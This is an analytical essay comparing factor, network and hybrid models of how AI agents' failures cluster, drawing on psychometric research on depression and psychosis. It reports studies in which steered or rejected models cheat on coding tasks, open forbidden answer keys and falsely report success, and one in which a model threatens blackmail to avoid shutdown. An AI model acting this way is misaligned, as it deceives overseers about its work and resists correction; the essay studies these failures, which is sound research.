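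A real agent differs from this model in several ways. The model's edges have no direction, but a false report at the end of a run cannot have caused a false belief at the start. Most runs are far too short for long-run percentages to mean much. Some edges may also be negative. In the coding run, an error message from an invalid command could have prompted the agent to open the start-up code and find the right file, in which case the second failure would have corrected the first.

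### Stable states and hysteresis

The clean and fully failing states of the strong network are alternative stable states, meaning that the network tends to stay in whichever one it is in. In the model, outside pressure, such as a harder task, raises b for all the failures. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can ignore chance and treat a failure as active whenever the rule gives it a probability above 50%, which happens when b + w × n is greater than zero.

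If b rises gradually from −3 in a clean run, the failures appear once b passes 0, in both the weak and the strong network. When b falls again, each failure has three active neighbours, so it stays active until b + 3w drops below zero. In the weak network this happens at b = −1.5, so the failures have cleared by the time b is back at −3. In the strong network it happens only at b = −6, so the failures persist when the task returns to its original difficulty. To clear them, the developer would have to make the task much easier than it was originally.

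This lag is called hysteresis. Between b = −6 and b = 0, the state of the strong network depends on its history as well as the current pressure. The starting value of −3 is the midpoint of this range, which is why the network in the table splits its time evenly between the two states. When the model includes randomness again, the network can also switch states by chance, though this may take a long time.

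Cramer and colleagues found the same behaviour in a larger simulation. They estimated the thresholds and weights for 14 symptoms of depression from interviews with 8,973 American twins, then simulated 10,000 moments in the life of one imaginary person. They varied the network's strength by multiplying all the weights by 0.8, 1.1 or 2. With the weakest network, the simulated person never had more than seven symptoms in the stretch they plotted, and recovered without outside help. With the strongest, the person quickly became depressed and stayed that way, although nothing stressful had happened.

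They then repeatedly raised and lowered the stress on every symptom. In the weakest network, the number of symptoms rose and fell smoothly. In the strongest, it jumped from 0 to 14 when stress reached about 2, on the simulation's arbitrary scale, and did not fall back until stress had dropped to about −4. Just before each jump, the number of symptoms at one moment better predicted the number at the next, because the network was recovering more slowly from small disturbances. This slower recovery is called critical slowing down, and Cramer and colleagues suggest that clinicians might use it as an early warning. An engineer could look for the same sign in an agent that recovers more and more slowly from minor errors, but a run of 30 steps provides little data for measuring it.

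These results show how such a network would behave if it existed, but not that patients have one. The simulation used weights drawn from differences between people to describe changes within one person, and links that hold between people need not hold within each of them. The researchers also doubled the weights to create the strongest network, and the precise form of the lag depends on such choices. In the simulation in *Modeling vulnerability and intervention targets in the Borderline Personality Disorder system* (2023), the strongly connected network's activation score dropped from about 70 to 19 as stress fell, and stress had to fall further before the score reached zero. In each of the two weaker networks, activation fell along nearly the same path as it had risen.

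There was little direct evidence from patients when these ideas took shape. Patients describe depression and their normal state as distinct moods, but according to *Major depressive disorder as a nonlinear dynamic system* (2015), nobody had yet tested the two-state hypothesis systematically, and the evidence from critical slowing down was indirect.

### Three ways for one failure to cause another

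The weight w measures how strong an edge is but not how it works. Earlier steps of a run affect later ones through the text in the model's context and through the environment. The text can transmit a failure in two ways, so an agent has at least three kinds of edge.

The simplest way one failure could cause another is imitation. In pre-training, a language model learns to continue a text in the way it began, and a careless text usually continues carelessly. A context full of malformed commands could therefore make another malformed command more likely, even in an unrelated part of the task. This effect is part of self-conditioning, a model's tendency to err more when its context contains its own errors. In the coding run, three failed attempts to reload a file might have made a skipped check more likely just by making the record look like the work of someone careless.

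An agent can also reason correctly from a false belief. If the service really did take its settings from config.yaml, changing the limit there would have been right, and looking for a way to reload the file would have been sensible. The fault is in the premise, which the agent wrote down earlier and did not question.

In the third kind of edge, one failure causes another by damaging the environment. An agent that deletes a file the tests depend on will later see tests fail for reasons unrelated to its current work. It may then try to fix code that was never broken. Even a perfect model could make this mistake if it had no memory of the deletion, because the evidence is misleading.

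An experimenter could tell the three mechanisms apart by testing which fix removes the effect. Correcting the false sentence would stop the model from reasoning from it, but would leave the malformed commands in the context to imitate. Replacing those commands with well-formed ones would reduce imitation but leave the false belief in place. Neither change would restore a deleted file. A single edge in a network diagram may combine all three mechanisms, and the diagram would look the same whichever was responsible.

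### Fourteen problem states in a language model

In the first version of their study, from April 2025, Lee and colleagues searched for self-sustaining symptoms in one model, Google's Gemma-2-27B. That version used 14 problem states, including anger, guilt, pessimism, impulsivity and grandiosity. The revised version covers 12 models and 12 states, six for depression and six for mania.

They measured the states with a sparse autoencoder, trained on labelled sentences to make one feature respond to expressions of guilt, another to expressions of hostility, and so on. Sentences that only analysed or denied a state did not count as expressing it. They also used each feature's direction to steer the model, where a strength of 0.1 meant adding a vector one-tenth as long as the model's own activation.

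In the first version, the model answered the same 22 questions at every step, with its earlier answers in context. Eight were general questions about topics such as its priorities, its emotions and other people. The other 14 asked whether it had each of the problem states. Lee and colleagues steered the model towards one state, but only while it answered the eight general questions, so any change in the other 14 answers had to come through the text. They steered for 50 steps, then continued the questions without steering until step 100.

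During the first 50 steps, activation spread from the steered state to the others. It persisted to step 100, although the steering had stopped at step 50. Lee and colleagues tried four corrective prompts, and none suppressed the activation completely.

The transcripts from the anger experiment show the spread. At step 4, the model still denied having manic moods. By step 8, it answered yes to all 14 questions. By step 16, the steered answers had become repetitive complaints that someone had stolen its voice. When the steering stopped, the repetition stopped too, but the model kept writing about its stolen voice. It wrote that it felt guilty for not protecting itself from the theft and that it wanted to compose a symphony about silence.

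Two of the three kinds of edge seem to be present here. The model described its urges as "a raging inferno" at steps 16, 32 and 52, which looks like imitation. The guilt is a new conclusion drawn from a theft that never happened, so it looks more like reasoning from a false belief. The third kind could not occur because the experiment had no environment for the model to damage.

To find out which states influenced which, Lee and colleagues applied a causal discovery algorithm to the activations at every step. The algorithm draws an arrow from one state to another if the first still helps to predict the second at the next step once the remaining states are known. The resulting graph contained cycles, as network theory requires. Lee and colleagues then fitted an equation to each state. On repetitions held out from the fitting, these equations explained 55% of the variance on average. Activations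 simulated from the graph correlated with the observed ones at 0.59.

### What the revised version added

The revised experiment controls the model's context more tightly. When the model answers one of the 30 questions, its context contains only the other 29 and its answers to them from the previous step. It excludes the model's previous answer to the same question and anything older. Lee and colleagues steered the model for 25 steps, then observed it for another 25. A state could persist only if the model kept regenerating it from its other answers. This answers the concern that an agent's failures may last simply because nobody erased them.

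Many of the states survived, and they formed two groups, symptoms of depression and symptoms of mania. Steering towards one symptom mostly activated others in the same group. The inferred graph had dense, positive links within each group and few links between them, most of which were weak or negative. Links were more widespread and denser in larger models.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the states resist correction. They gave the models a question-and-answer history in which either several states were active together or a single state was active in every answer, so that total activation was similar. They then asked for normal, neutral answers. The instruction worked less well when several states were active. This difference grew with model size, even though larger models followed the instruction better overall. In most of the models with fewer than four billion parameters, the instruction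 worked better when several states were active.

The revised version also tested behaviour in two simulations. In one, the steered model replied to another model that asked for help with a personal problem. In the other, two models collected coconuts and could invest, do nothing or raid each other. Strengthening the feature for negativity bias in Qwen3-32B led to fewer helpful choices and more aggressive, deceptive, apologetic and avoidant ones. This part of the study is closest to an agent at work, but its results fit the latent-cause view at least as well as the network view, because one internal change altered many behaviours.

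### Links between states or one shared mood

Once the steering stops, the model's weights and activations are as they would normally be, and only the text connects one step to the next. So the persistence is real contagion, in the sense that earlier answers cause later ones. It is less clear whether it spreads through links between particular states, such as guilt causing pessimism. The earlier answers might instead set a general tone, such as bitterness, that affects every new answer. Guilt and pessimism would then both result from the tone, a latent cause that the text renews at each step.

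We cannot use the causal graph to decide between these accounts, because the algorithm that produced it assumes that no hidden variable influences several states at once. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and often hard to justify. If a shared tone does influence the states, the algorithm would tend to produce a densely connected graph with cycles, which is the pattern they found.

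The two groups in the revised version are better evidence. A single negative tone would have raised the symptoms of depression and mania together, much as happened in the anger transcripts. But two tones, one gloomy and one boastful, would explain the groups even if individual symptoms were not linked. To support specific links, an experiment would have to show differences within a group, for example that changing the answers about guilt alters self-esteem but not risk-aversion.

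Lee and colleagues consider a similar objection, that the models were merely keeping their answers consistent. They reply that a history with one state throughout is more consistent than one with several, so it should have been harder to correct, but in the larger models it was easier. This is a reasonable argument against the simplest form of the objection, but the histories also differed in how they were produced. Those with several states came from a model building on its own answers for 25 or 50 steps, while those with one state came from a single step in which every answer was steered. The longer process may have produced a more convincing character, which may be harder to drop.

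They also doubt explanations based on personas, which they consider too vague to test. This objection is less persuasive now that OpenAI's researchers have measured, strengthened and suppressed a persona feature in GPT-4o. Someone could check whether such a feature becomes more active as the symptoms spread, and whether suppressing it ends all the symptoms at once.

The experimental setup may also account for some of the spread. The first prompt asked the model for thoughts it had not yet expressed, which would push it from one state to the next even if the states had no influence on one another. The states still spread when the revised prompt drops this request, but that prompt tells the model that it is capable of subjective experience and asks it to describe that experience, which encourages a coherent emotional story. Lee and colleagues also ran three preliminary steps containing only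 steered answers, to give the spread a favourable start. These choices make sense for testing whether self-sustaining states are possible, but they make the results a poor guide to how often such states would arise without help.

The figure of 0.55 also calls for some caution. Lee and colleagues fitted the equations on some repetitions and tested them on others, but they had used all ten to decide which arrows the graph should contain, so the test data had helped shape the graph being tested. All ten repetitions also came from the same model answering the same questions. Even a fully independent test would have measured how well the graph predicts, and a graph can predict well even if its arrows are wrong.

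Finally, nothing in these experiments could contradict the model. Nobody had stolen its voice, but no tool output showed this, and the next set of questions arrived regardless of its answers. Failed commands and failed tests contradict a coding agent all the time. These may set off further failures, as in the invented run, or lead the agent to discover its mistake. Network theory allows for both outcomes but does not predict which is more common, and experiments in which a model only answers questions about itself cannot show which is.

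## Models that combine a shared state with contagion

In the factor model, failures cannot change the hidden condition, and the network model has no hidden condition. A third position is that an agent may have a hidden state that varies during a run, that failures can raise this state, and that a raised state makes further failures more likely.

In the invented coding run, the failed attempts to reload the configuration might have raised a state we could call pressure. Pressure would have made the agent more willing to take shortcuts, so it skipped the tests and reported success anyway. In this model, each failure raises the pressure, which makes another failure more likely. The invalid commands need no direct link to the skipped tests, because they can affect them through pressure. Pressure is also a common cause of the skipped tests and the false report, since it makes both more likely.

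### Dispositions and states

A disposition, like irritability in a person, is a lasting tendency. Training builds it into the model's weights, so it is the same at every step of every run. A state, like anger, is a pattern of internal activity that depends on what has happened so far in the run. The model recomputes its state from the record at each step, so the state does not carry over to a new run with an empty record.

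Let s_t be the state at step t, and let f_t be 1 if something goes wrong at that step and 0 if nothing does. A simple rule for the state is

s_(t+1) = μ + ρ(s_t − μ) + k × f_t

Here μ (mu) is the state's resting level, ρ (rho) is the share of any excess over that level that carries over to the next step, and k is how far one failure raises the state. The factor model's formula, with s_t in place of θ, then gives the chance of each failure. If k is zero and a run starts at the resting level, the state stays there and the rule reduces to the factor model.

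Suppose that μ = 0, ρ = 0.8 and k = 1, and that a failure type has a = 1 and b = −3. The chance of this failure is 5% at the start of a run, 12% after one failure and 36% after three in a row. After five more steps without a failure, it is still 10%. A model with a worse disposition, μ = 1, would have a 12% chance from the first step, before any failure. Someone who knew only that the chance was 12% at a single step could not tell which model produced it.

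Training can affect k as well as μ. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models a task and then rejected their answers over several turns. A judge model scored the frustration expressed in each reply from 0 to 10. Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached 5 or more, compared with under 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. When the tasks were ordinary user requests, no model reached 5 before the third turn, so a test with a single question would have missed the difference.

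To find out where the difference came from, Soligo and colleagues had several models continue the same half-written replies. Gemma, Qwen and OLMo showed similar levels of frustration with only pre-training. The later training that turns such models into assistants raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. Gemma seems mainly to have acquired a tendency to react strongly to rejection, which corresponds to a large k.

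### Desperation and cheating

Frustrated wording matters here only if the state behind it leads to other failures. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026) tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the technology site The Decoder, the researchers used 1,000 generated stories per emotion to find each emotion's direction in the model's internal activity. When they gave the model a coding task it could not solve honestly, activity along the "desperate" direction rose as its attempts kept failing.

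They then steered the model along that direction. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering towards desperation raised cheating on such tasks from 5% to 70%. It also raised blackmail from 22% to 72% in a test where the model learns that it faces shutdown and could threaten to expose an affair to prevent it. Steering towards calm made blackmail less common.

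This result fits neither model in its strict form, because failures raise the state and the state can also change misconduct without additional failures. A defender of the latent-cause view can point out that one internal change affected two very different kinds of misconduct, with no extra failures needed. A network theorist can reply that the state normally rises because the agent keeps failing, so desperation may be the unobserved process by which the edge from failed attempts to cheating works.

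Some of the experiment's results also don't fit the simple rule above, in which a higher state always means more of a given failure. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, found a similar state in three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B. They used everyday stories, none of which involved cheating, to extract a direction for "task badness" (roughly, how badly a task is going). In all three models, activity along this direction rose as failures accumulated. On very hard or impossible coding tasks, it also rose over the turns before the model cheated. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction made Qwen cheat less, and worked better than steering against desperation.

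Two of their other findings limit what the state can explain. In GPT-OSS, task badness was higher in runs that ended in cheating than in runs the model solved honestly, but it did not distinguish cheating runs from honest failures. In that model, the state may reflect only that the task is going badly, while something else determines whether the model cheats. When the researchers subtracted a larger amount of task badness from Qwen, the model began to read failing tests as passing, the kind of false belief that leads to false reports of success. Lowering the state therefore reduced one failure but produced another, which would not happen if a single state made every failure more likely.

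### Does the state matter without steering?

Steering can push a model's activity further than any real run would. In an experiment by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, reviewed by Jhaveri and colleagues, steering models along a "pain" direction raised the share of harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%. Conversations that raised activity along the same direction without steering never led to a harmful choice.

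Jhaveri and colleagues therefore ran a test on Gemma 3 27B with no steering. In each of 72 scenarios, the model received either a series of rejections or the same number of neutral replies. It then had a chance to misbehave by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle, opening a forbidden answer key, agreeing with a false statement or giving up. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections and in 49% after seven neutral replies. Because the experimenters decided which conversations contained rejections, the rejections must have caused the increase. Nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common.

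The evidence that a state carried this effect is mixed. Probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, measured frustration and desperation just before each opportunity to misbehave. The odds of misbehaviour were about 31% higher for each standard deviation increase in either reading, even after adjustment for the number of rejections. The frustration that a judge could see in the text did not predict misbehaviour, which suggests that the internal activity contained information missing from the text. However, steering Gemma towards desperation lowered misbehaviour by four percentage points, about as much as steering in a random direction did. Because the steering was weak, this result is only slight evidence against a causal role.

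The effect was also narrow, since Gemma was no worse at correcting arithmetic errors after rejection. It was at least partly short-lived, because the frustration in Gemma's replies fell almost to zero after one neutral turn, although its answers to a questionnaire about negative feelings stayed raised. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that there is probably a family of related states rather than a single one. In the rule above, each state would need its own ρ and loadings.

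They also fine-tuned several versions of Gemma and had each one continue the same conversation histories, which the original model had produced. All of them misbehaved less than the original. Most improved about as much after neutral histories as after rejections, which looks like a lower μ. In two versions, the extra misbehaviour caused by rejection also shrank, by 12.5 and 18.7 percentage points, as it would if k had fallen. One of these was trained towards a joyful character and the other on documents that describe failure more positively.

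### Hybrid models in psychometrics

Psychometricians, who build statistical models of psychological measurements, worked out how to combine the two views before anyone applied them to agents. Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016), in *Generalized Network Psychometrics*, start from the factor model for continuous measurements, such as ratings of how severe each symptom is:

Σ = ΛΨΛᵀ + Θ

Σ (sigma) is the table of variances and covariances that the model predicts for the symptoms. Λ (lambda) contains the loadings, and Ψ (psi) the variances and covariances of the latent variables. Θ (theta) contains the variances and covariances of the residuals, the parts of the symptoms that the latent variables don't explain. In the standard model, the residuals are uncorrelated, so every entry of Θ off the diagonal is zero.

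The first hybrid puts a network inside Ψ, so the latent variables influence one another while each still causes its own set of symptoms. An agent's carelessness and overconfidence, for example, might each produce several kinds of failure and also make each other worse. The second hybrid puts the network inside Θ, which allows direct links between symptoms in addition to the effects of the latent variables. In the coding run, a general tendency to cut corners might make all four failures more likely, while the false belief about config.yaml also led directly to the invalid commands.

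The second hybrid addresses a weakness of factor models and one of network models. A factor model is wrong if tiredness directly impairs concentration, whatever a person's level of depression. If a latent variable does underlie all the symptoms, a network model without one tends to need an edge between every pair. But the links in Θ are not always causal. Epskamp and colleagues mention a health questionnaire with one item about being able to walk more than a kilometre and another about a few hundred metres. Anyone who can walk the first distance can walk the second, so the answers are bound to be related. The overlap between "skipped check" and "false report" could create a link in the same way.

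The second hybrid can include only a few extra links. Four measurements have ten variances and covariances. A model with one latent variable uses eight parameters, four loadings and four leftover variances. Adding two direct links brings the total to ten, which is enough to reproduce almost any data exactly. Most of the six possible links therefore have to be zero for the model to be testable.

### A combined model of psychosis

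*Evidence for the Network Theory of Mental Disorders* (Buchwald, Vignes and colleagues, 2026) compared a latent-variable model, a network model and a combination of the two, using clinicians' ratings of 795 people at very high risk of psychosis and 1,446 people with schizophrenia. The latent-variable model had one factor for "positive" symptoms, such as delusions, and one for "negative" symptoms, such as social withdrawal. The network model had only arrows between symptoms, and the combined model had both the factors and the arrows.

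An algorithm chose the arrows using about an eighth of each dataset. Buchwald and colleagues then fitted all three models to the rest, and repeated the procedure five times with different splits. The table gives the range of results on two common measures of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) should be above about 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) below about 0.06.

| Model | CFI, high risk | RMSEA, high risk | CFI, schizophrenia | RMSEA, schizophrenia |
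|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors only | 0.871–0.884 | 0.101–0.106 | 0.723–0.743 | 0.122–0.125 |
| Network only | 0.839–0.929 | 0.090–0.127 | 0.885–0.910 | 0.079–0.092 |
| Combined | 0.956–0.987 | 0.045–0.076 | 0.946–0.978 | 0.047–0.066 |

The combined model fitted best in every split. Adding the arrows to the factors also improved the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, so the model's added flexibility alone does not explain the better fit.

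The network model's reported BIC was much better than those of the other two models, but this is probably an artefact. The combined model contains all the network's arrows, and in the first high-risk split it fitted the observed covariances much better, with a chi-square of 58.5 against 230.5 (lower is better). Yet its reported likelihood was far worse, which is impossible if both likelihoods describe the same data. The parameter counts suggest that the software excluded symptoms with no incoming arrows from the network model's likelihood, so that model's BIC covers fewer symptoms and cannot be compared with the other models' BICs.

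Buchwald and colleagues claim only partial support for network theory, which seems right. The two factors came from the rating scales' manuals and were already known to fit poorly, so some of the arrows may reflect factors the model left out. In the best-fitting model of schizophrenia, the strongest arrow joined emotional withdrawal to apathetic social withdrawal, which are nearly two descriptions of the same thing. A statistical test rejected all 30 fitted models, and two of the ten combined models produced negative variances, which are impossible. The five splits reused most of the same people, so they are not independent replications. Because the ratings came from a single point in time and the algorithm forbids cycles, the study could not test for a loop from symptoms to a state and back.

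### Comparing the two accounts over time

Aristodemou, Kievit and colleagues (2023), in *Common Cause Versus Dynamic Mutualism*, did follow people over time. They studied 1,482 young people in Zurich at four ages between about 13 and 20, and 6,443 mostly older Europeans over five rounds of interviews. In the common-cause model, one general factor changes and takes all the symptoms with it. In the mutualism model, problems in one area affect later changes in another:

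change in y_1 = φ × earlier y_1 + γ × earlier y_2

The parameter φ (phi) relates the change in a problem's level to the earlier level of the same problem, and γ (gamma) relates it to the earlier level of a different problem. If problems reinforce one another, most γ values should be positive.

In the Zurich data, the mutualism model fitted better than the common-cause model on every measure the researchers had chosen in advance. The CFI was poor for both models (0.795 for mutualism and 0.749 for the common cause), and the RMSEA was good for both (0.031 and 0.034). But there was little sign of the mutualism mechanism, since only five of the 36 values of γ were statistically significant, three of them positive and two negative. The mutualism model also allowed changes in different areas to be correlated for unmeasured reasons, which may account for much of its better fit.

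The depression data from the older group gave a less clear result. The CFI and BIC favoured mutualism, while the RMSEA favoured the common cause. Only two of the eight γ values were significant. Both were positive, and one was negligible in size.

The weak results may be partly because interviews were two years or more apart in both studies, whereas a bad night causes tiredness by the next morning. This is easier to study in agents, because a researcher can examine every step.

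Aristodemou and colleagues conclude that neither account is enough on its own, and suggest a hybrid much like the loop in agents. A general vulnerability would make each symptom easier to trigger, and symptoms would increase the vulnerability, as when lost sleep affects the body's response to stress. If the vulnerability outlasts the symptoms, this might also explain why depression returns after ketamine has lifted them. But the researchers did not fit a hybrid model, so their results support it only by showing the weaknesses of the alternatives.

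### Can a hybrid be wrong?

A model with hidden states, direct links and arrows in both directions can fit almost any pattern of failures. A researcher can attribute clustering within runs to a rise in the hidden state, a lack of clustering to the state fading quickly, and a kind of failure that doesn't follow the others to a different state. Better fit is therefore weak evidence for a hybrid model, even when the statistics penalise extra parameters.

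The best reply is that a hybrid model predicts separately how changing the shared state and changing a failure would affect later failures. The table shows these predictions for three simple cases.

| Intervention | Hidden condition that failures don't affect | Direct links only | Loop through a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent an early failure | No change | Rarer | Rarer |
| Leave the early failure in place and lower the condition or state | Rarer | No change | Rarer |
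| Prevent the early failure, but keep the condition or state as high as if it had happened | No change | Rarer | No change |

With both a loop and direct links, later failures in the last row would become somewhat rarer, but less so than in the first row.

Existing results cover parts of this table, mostly in different models. The rejections in Gemma are close to the first row, since the experimenters added setbacks and misbehaviour rose. Subtracting task badness from Qwen belongs in the second row, because Qwen cheated less even though the failed attempts were still in its context. The last row is the hardest to test, because experimenters must hold the state steady without changing anything else. Such interventions can easily have side effects, as Qwen's misreading of failing tests shows.

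The reply also requires researchers to choose a state before they see the result. If they could look for a new state each time an old one failed, no result would count against the hybrid. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues partly met this requirement by extracting their direction from stories unrelated to cheating. The direction's failure to separate cheating from honest failure in GPT-OSS therefore counts against the hypothesis that the state it represents drives cheating in every model.

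## What correlations between failures can and cannot show

Testing a hybrid model requires interventions, which are expensive on long agent runs. Using records of past runs is cheaper. A researcher could label the failures in a few thousand runs and count how often each combination occurs. But for the simplest versions of the two models, the researcher could not tell from these counts whether a hidden condition or a network produced the failures, because both models fit the same counts exactly.

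### One set of counts, two models

The network of four failures described earlier is a small example of the Ising model, which physicists devised to explain magnetism. Its particles point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. In 2003, the psychologist Peter Molenaar suspected that the Ising model was closely related to the factor model for yes-or-no data. Three later works set out the connection: *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016), *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) and *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018).

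The derivation is short when all the edges are equal. A particular combination with S active failures has a probability proportional to

exp(bS + wS(S − 1)/2) = exp((b − w/2)S) × exp(wS²/2)

Without the last term, the formula would be a product of separate terms, one for each failure, and the failures would be independent. All the interaction is in the square. The mathematician Mark Kac showed in the 1960s how to remove a square like this by replacing it with an average. If θ follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the average of exp(tθ) is exp(t²/2). Setting t = √w S gives

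exp(wS²/2) = average over θ of exp(√w θS)

Inside the average, S is no longer squared. Since S is just x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4, the expression for any given θ splits into

exp((b − w/2 + √w θ)x_1) × … × exp((b − w/2 + √w θ)x_4)

This is a product with one term per failure, so the failures are independent once θ is known. Each has the probability

P(x_i = 1 | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(√w θ + b − w/2)))

which is the factor model with a loading of √w and an intercept of b − w/2. For the strongly connected network, with b = −3 and w = 2, the loading is 1.41 and the intercept is −4. Nobody has added a hidden condition to the network. The variable θ is a by-product of the algebra, but the counts would look the same if it were real.

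In the equivalent factor model, θ follows a mixture of five normal curves rather than a single normal distribution, because the term that turns each factor into a probability also reweights θ. There is one curve for each possible number of active failures. The curve for k failures is centred at √w × k, and its weight is the probability of having k failures. In the strong network, the two heaviest curves are centred at 0 and 5.7 and have about 40% of the weight each, so the distribution has two humps. Each failure has about a 2% chance of being active near the lower hump and about a 98% chance near the upper one. With weak edges (w = 0.5), nearly all the weight is on two curves so close together that they form a single hump.

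A researcher who assumed a normal θ might therefore notice strong edges from the model's poor fit. Marsman and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases at a time from an equally connected network of 20 nodes. On the scale used here, a normal θ was adequate up to an edge strength of about 0.22 and clearly wrong from about 0.26. Edges this weak are enough to spoil the fit because every node has 19 neighbours. But a hidden condition that comes in two kinds, such as careless and careful runs, would also produce a two-humped θ, so the two humps don't prove there is a network. Marsman and colleagues got a much better fit by letting θ be a mixture of two normal curves.

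### Forcing one failure off

If a developer makes one failure in the strong network impossible, for example by having the harness block every malformed command, each of the others drops from being active 50% of the time to 11%. The 11% comes from the remaining three-failure network, which has the same b and w. Its relative weights for zero, one, two and three active failures are 1, 0.149, 0.055 and 0.050, so the average number active is 0.33, or 0.11 for each failure.

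In the equivalent factor model, blocking the commands does nothing to θ, so the other three stay at 50%.

| Chance of each other failure | Network | Equivalent factor model |
|---|---|---|
| When the first failure happens to be absent | 11% | 11% |
| When the first failure happens to be present | 89% | 89% |
| When a developer prevents the first failure | 11% | 50% |

A record of past runs can supply only the first two rows, and they are identical. In the factor model, a run without malformed commands probably has a low θ, so the other failures are also rare in it. Once the developer blocks malformed commands in every run, their absence is no longer evidence about θ.

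The correlations are equal in both cases, but the same repair prevents most of the remaining failures in one case and none in the other. A developer who found an 89% against 11% split in the logs and expected a command filter to fix the agent would be assuming that the failures form a causal network without having tested it.

Marsman and colleagues conclude that network and factor models are equivalent as statistical descriptions of a dataset, but not as theories of what produced it. They add that the equivalence returns after every intervention. The new counts for the three remaining failures also fit a factor model with the same loading and intercept as before, but θ would now need 80% of its weight on the lowest curve instead of 40%. Someone who still favored the hidden condition would have to say that blocking malformed commands had improved the condition itself. They would then have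 to give up the claim that failures don't affect the condition, and accept a loop in which failures raise a shared state. Marsman and colleagues note that forcing one variable off cannot distinguish a network from a latent variable that is affected by its own symptoms.

### Correlations that come from selection

Kruis and Maris showed that a third mechanism gives the same distribution. Unrelated failures can appear correlated if a researcher selects runs in a way that depends on those failures.

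In the four-failure example, suppose each failure occurs in half of all runs, independently of the others. A researcher keeps every run with no failures or all four, 5% of runs with one or three, and 1.8% of runs with two. The remaining runs match the strong network exactly, including the 89% and 11%. No real dataset would have exactly this filter, but a team that collected clear successes and complete disasters and left out ambiguous cases would be filtering its runs in a similar way.

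More ordinary filters tend to create negative correlations. Suppose two unrelated failures each occur in 20% of runs, and a researcher studies only runs with at least one of them. The second failure then appears in 20% of the runs that have the first and in all of the runs that don't, so the two seem to prevent each other. Agent data is prone to this because researchers often start from runs that went wrong. For instance, the episodes from real coding sessions described earlier all involve a developer who visibly objected.

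### All-positive correlations without a common cause

The argument that a positive manifold points to a common cause began in intelligence research. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, and he later attributed this to general intelligence, g. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, write that this explanation dominated for almost a century, until Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism in 2006. Under mutualism, separate abilities help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier for a child, and reading enlarges the vocabulary.

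In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit K plus a share m of the other's level:

y_1 = K_1 + m × y_2 and y_2 = K_2 + m × y_1

Suppose the two limits are uncorrelated and vary equally across children. Solving the equations then gives a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²) between the two abilities, which is 0.55 when m = 0.3. A factor analyst would find a fairly strong general factor, although no child in this model has any general ability.

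An older alternative, which Marsman and colleagues trace to Godfrey Thomson in 1916, is that tests may correlate because each draws on many small mental processes, some of which it shares with other tests. Failure types could correlate for the same reason. For instance, misreading a tool's output can contribute to a false belief, a bad command and a wrong report.

Finding a general factor adds little to the observation that the correlations are positive. *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015), from the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebooks, explains why. By a theorem of linear algebra, if every correlation is positive, the first principal component, which is the dimension that accounts for the most variance, must load positively on every variable. The average correlation also sets a minimum for the share of variance this component explains. The general alignment factor found across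 language models came from 37 standardised scores with an average correlation of 0.54, so the first component had to explain at least 55% of the variance, whatever caused the correlations.

The behaviours could not have influenced one another during those tests, because each scenario was a separate conversation. If they did influence one another, it was in training, where learning to report results honestly might also make a model more willing to admit uncertainty. That would be a network of behaviours during training, which differs from a cascade within a run.

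### Differences between models and changes within a run

Two failures can be positively correlated across models and negatively correlated within each model's runs. In an invented example, two models each complete the same number of runs.

| | Runs with an invalid command | False reports, with an invalid command | False reports, without one | False reports overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
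| Model B | 10% | 5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Both together | 30% | 17.5% | 20.7% | 19.8% |

Model A produces more invalid commands and more false reports than model B, so a comparison of models would suggest a general factor of unreliability. Yet within each model, false reports are half as common in runs with an invalid command as in runs without one, perhaps because the error message prompts the agent to check its work. When the runs of both models are pooled, the two failures have only a slight negative correlation. All three results are correct, but choosing between the models requires the first, while designing a monitor for model A requires the second.

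A factor that distinguishes models may not vary within a model. If it doesn't, it cannot explain why one model's failures cluster in some attempts at a task, because failures in the factor model are independent when θ is fixed.

Research on patients has the same difficulty. *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* (de Beurs, Bockting and colleagues, 2021) presents a network of 19 questionnaire items, answered once by each of 366 people admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt. The most central item was a desire to harm oneself. But the edges describe how patients differ from one another, and de Beurs and colleagues point out that nobody knows how central items in group data translate to an individual. An agent developer is better placed because they can run the same model on the same task hundreds of times.

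### Is the latent-variable model at fault?

*Don't blame the model* (Bringmann and Eronen, 2018) argues that network theorists often motivate their approach in a misguided way, by saying that a latent variable suits a tumour but not depression. According to the paper, latent-variable models are not inherently problematic, and no clear boundary separates them from network models. It also argues that the contrast has oversimplified the relationship between medical diseases and mental disorders, and has led to unrealistic expectations about how to test the network approach. It considers other contrasts more essential, such as the one between static models and dynamic models, which describe change over time.

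The equivalence results support the view that the boundary between causal networks and hidden disorders is statistically blurred. The boundary also depends on what has been measured. Suppose that pressure builds up in an agent and makes several failures more likely. Until someone measures the pressure, it is a latent variable. If a probe can detect it, a researcher can draw it as another node in the network, with an arrow to each failure, even though the agent hasn't changed.

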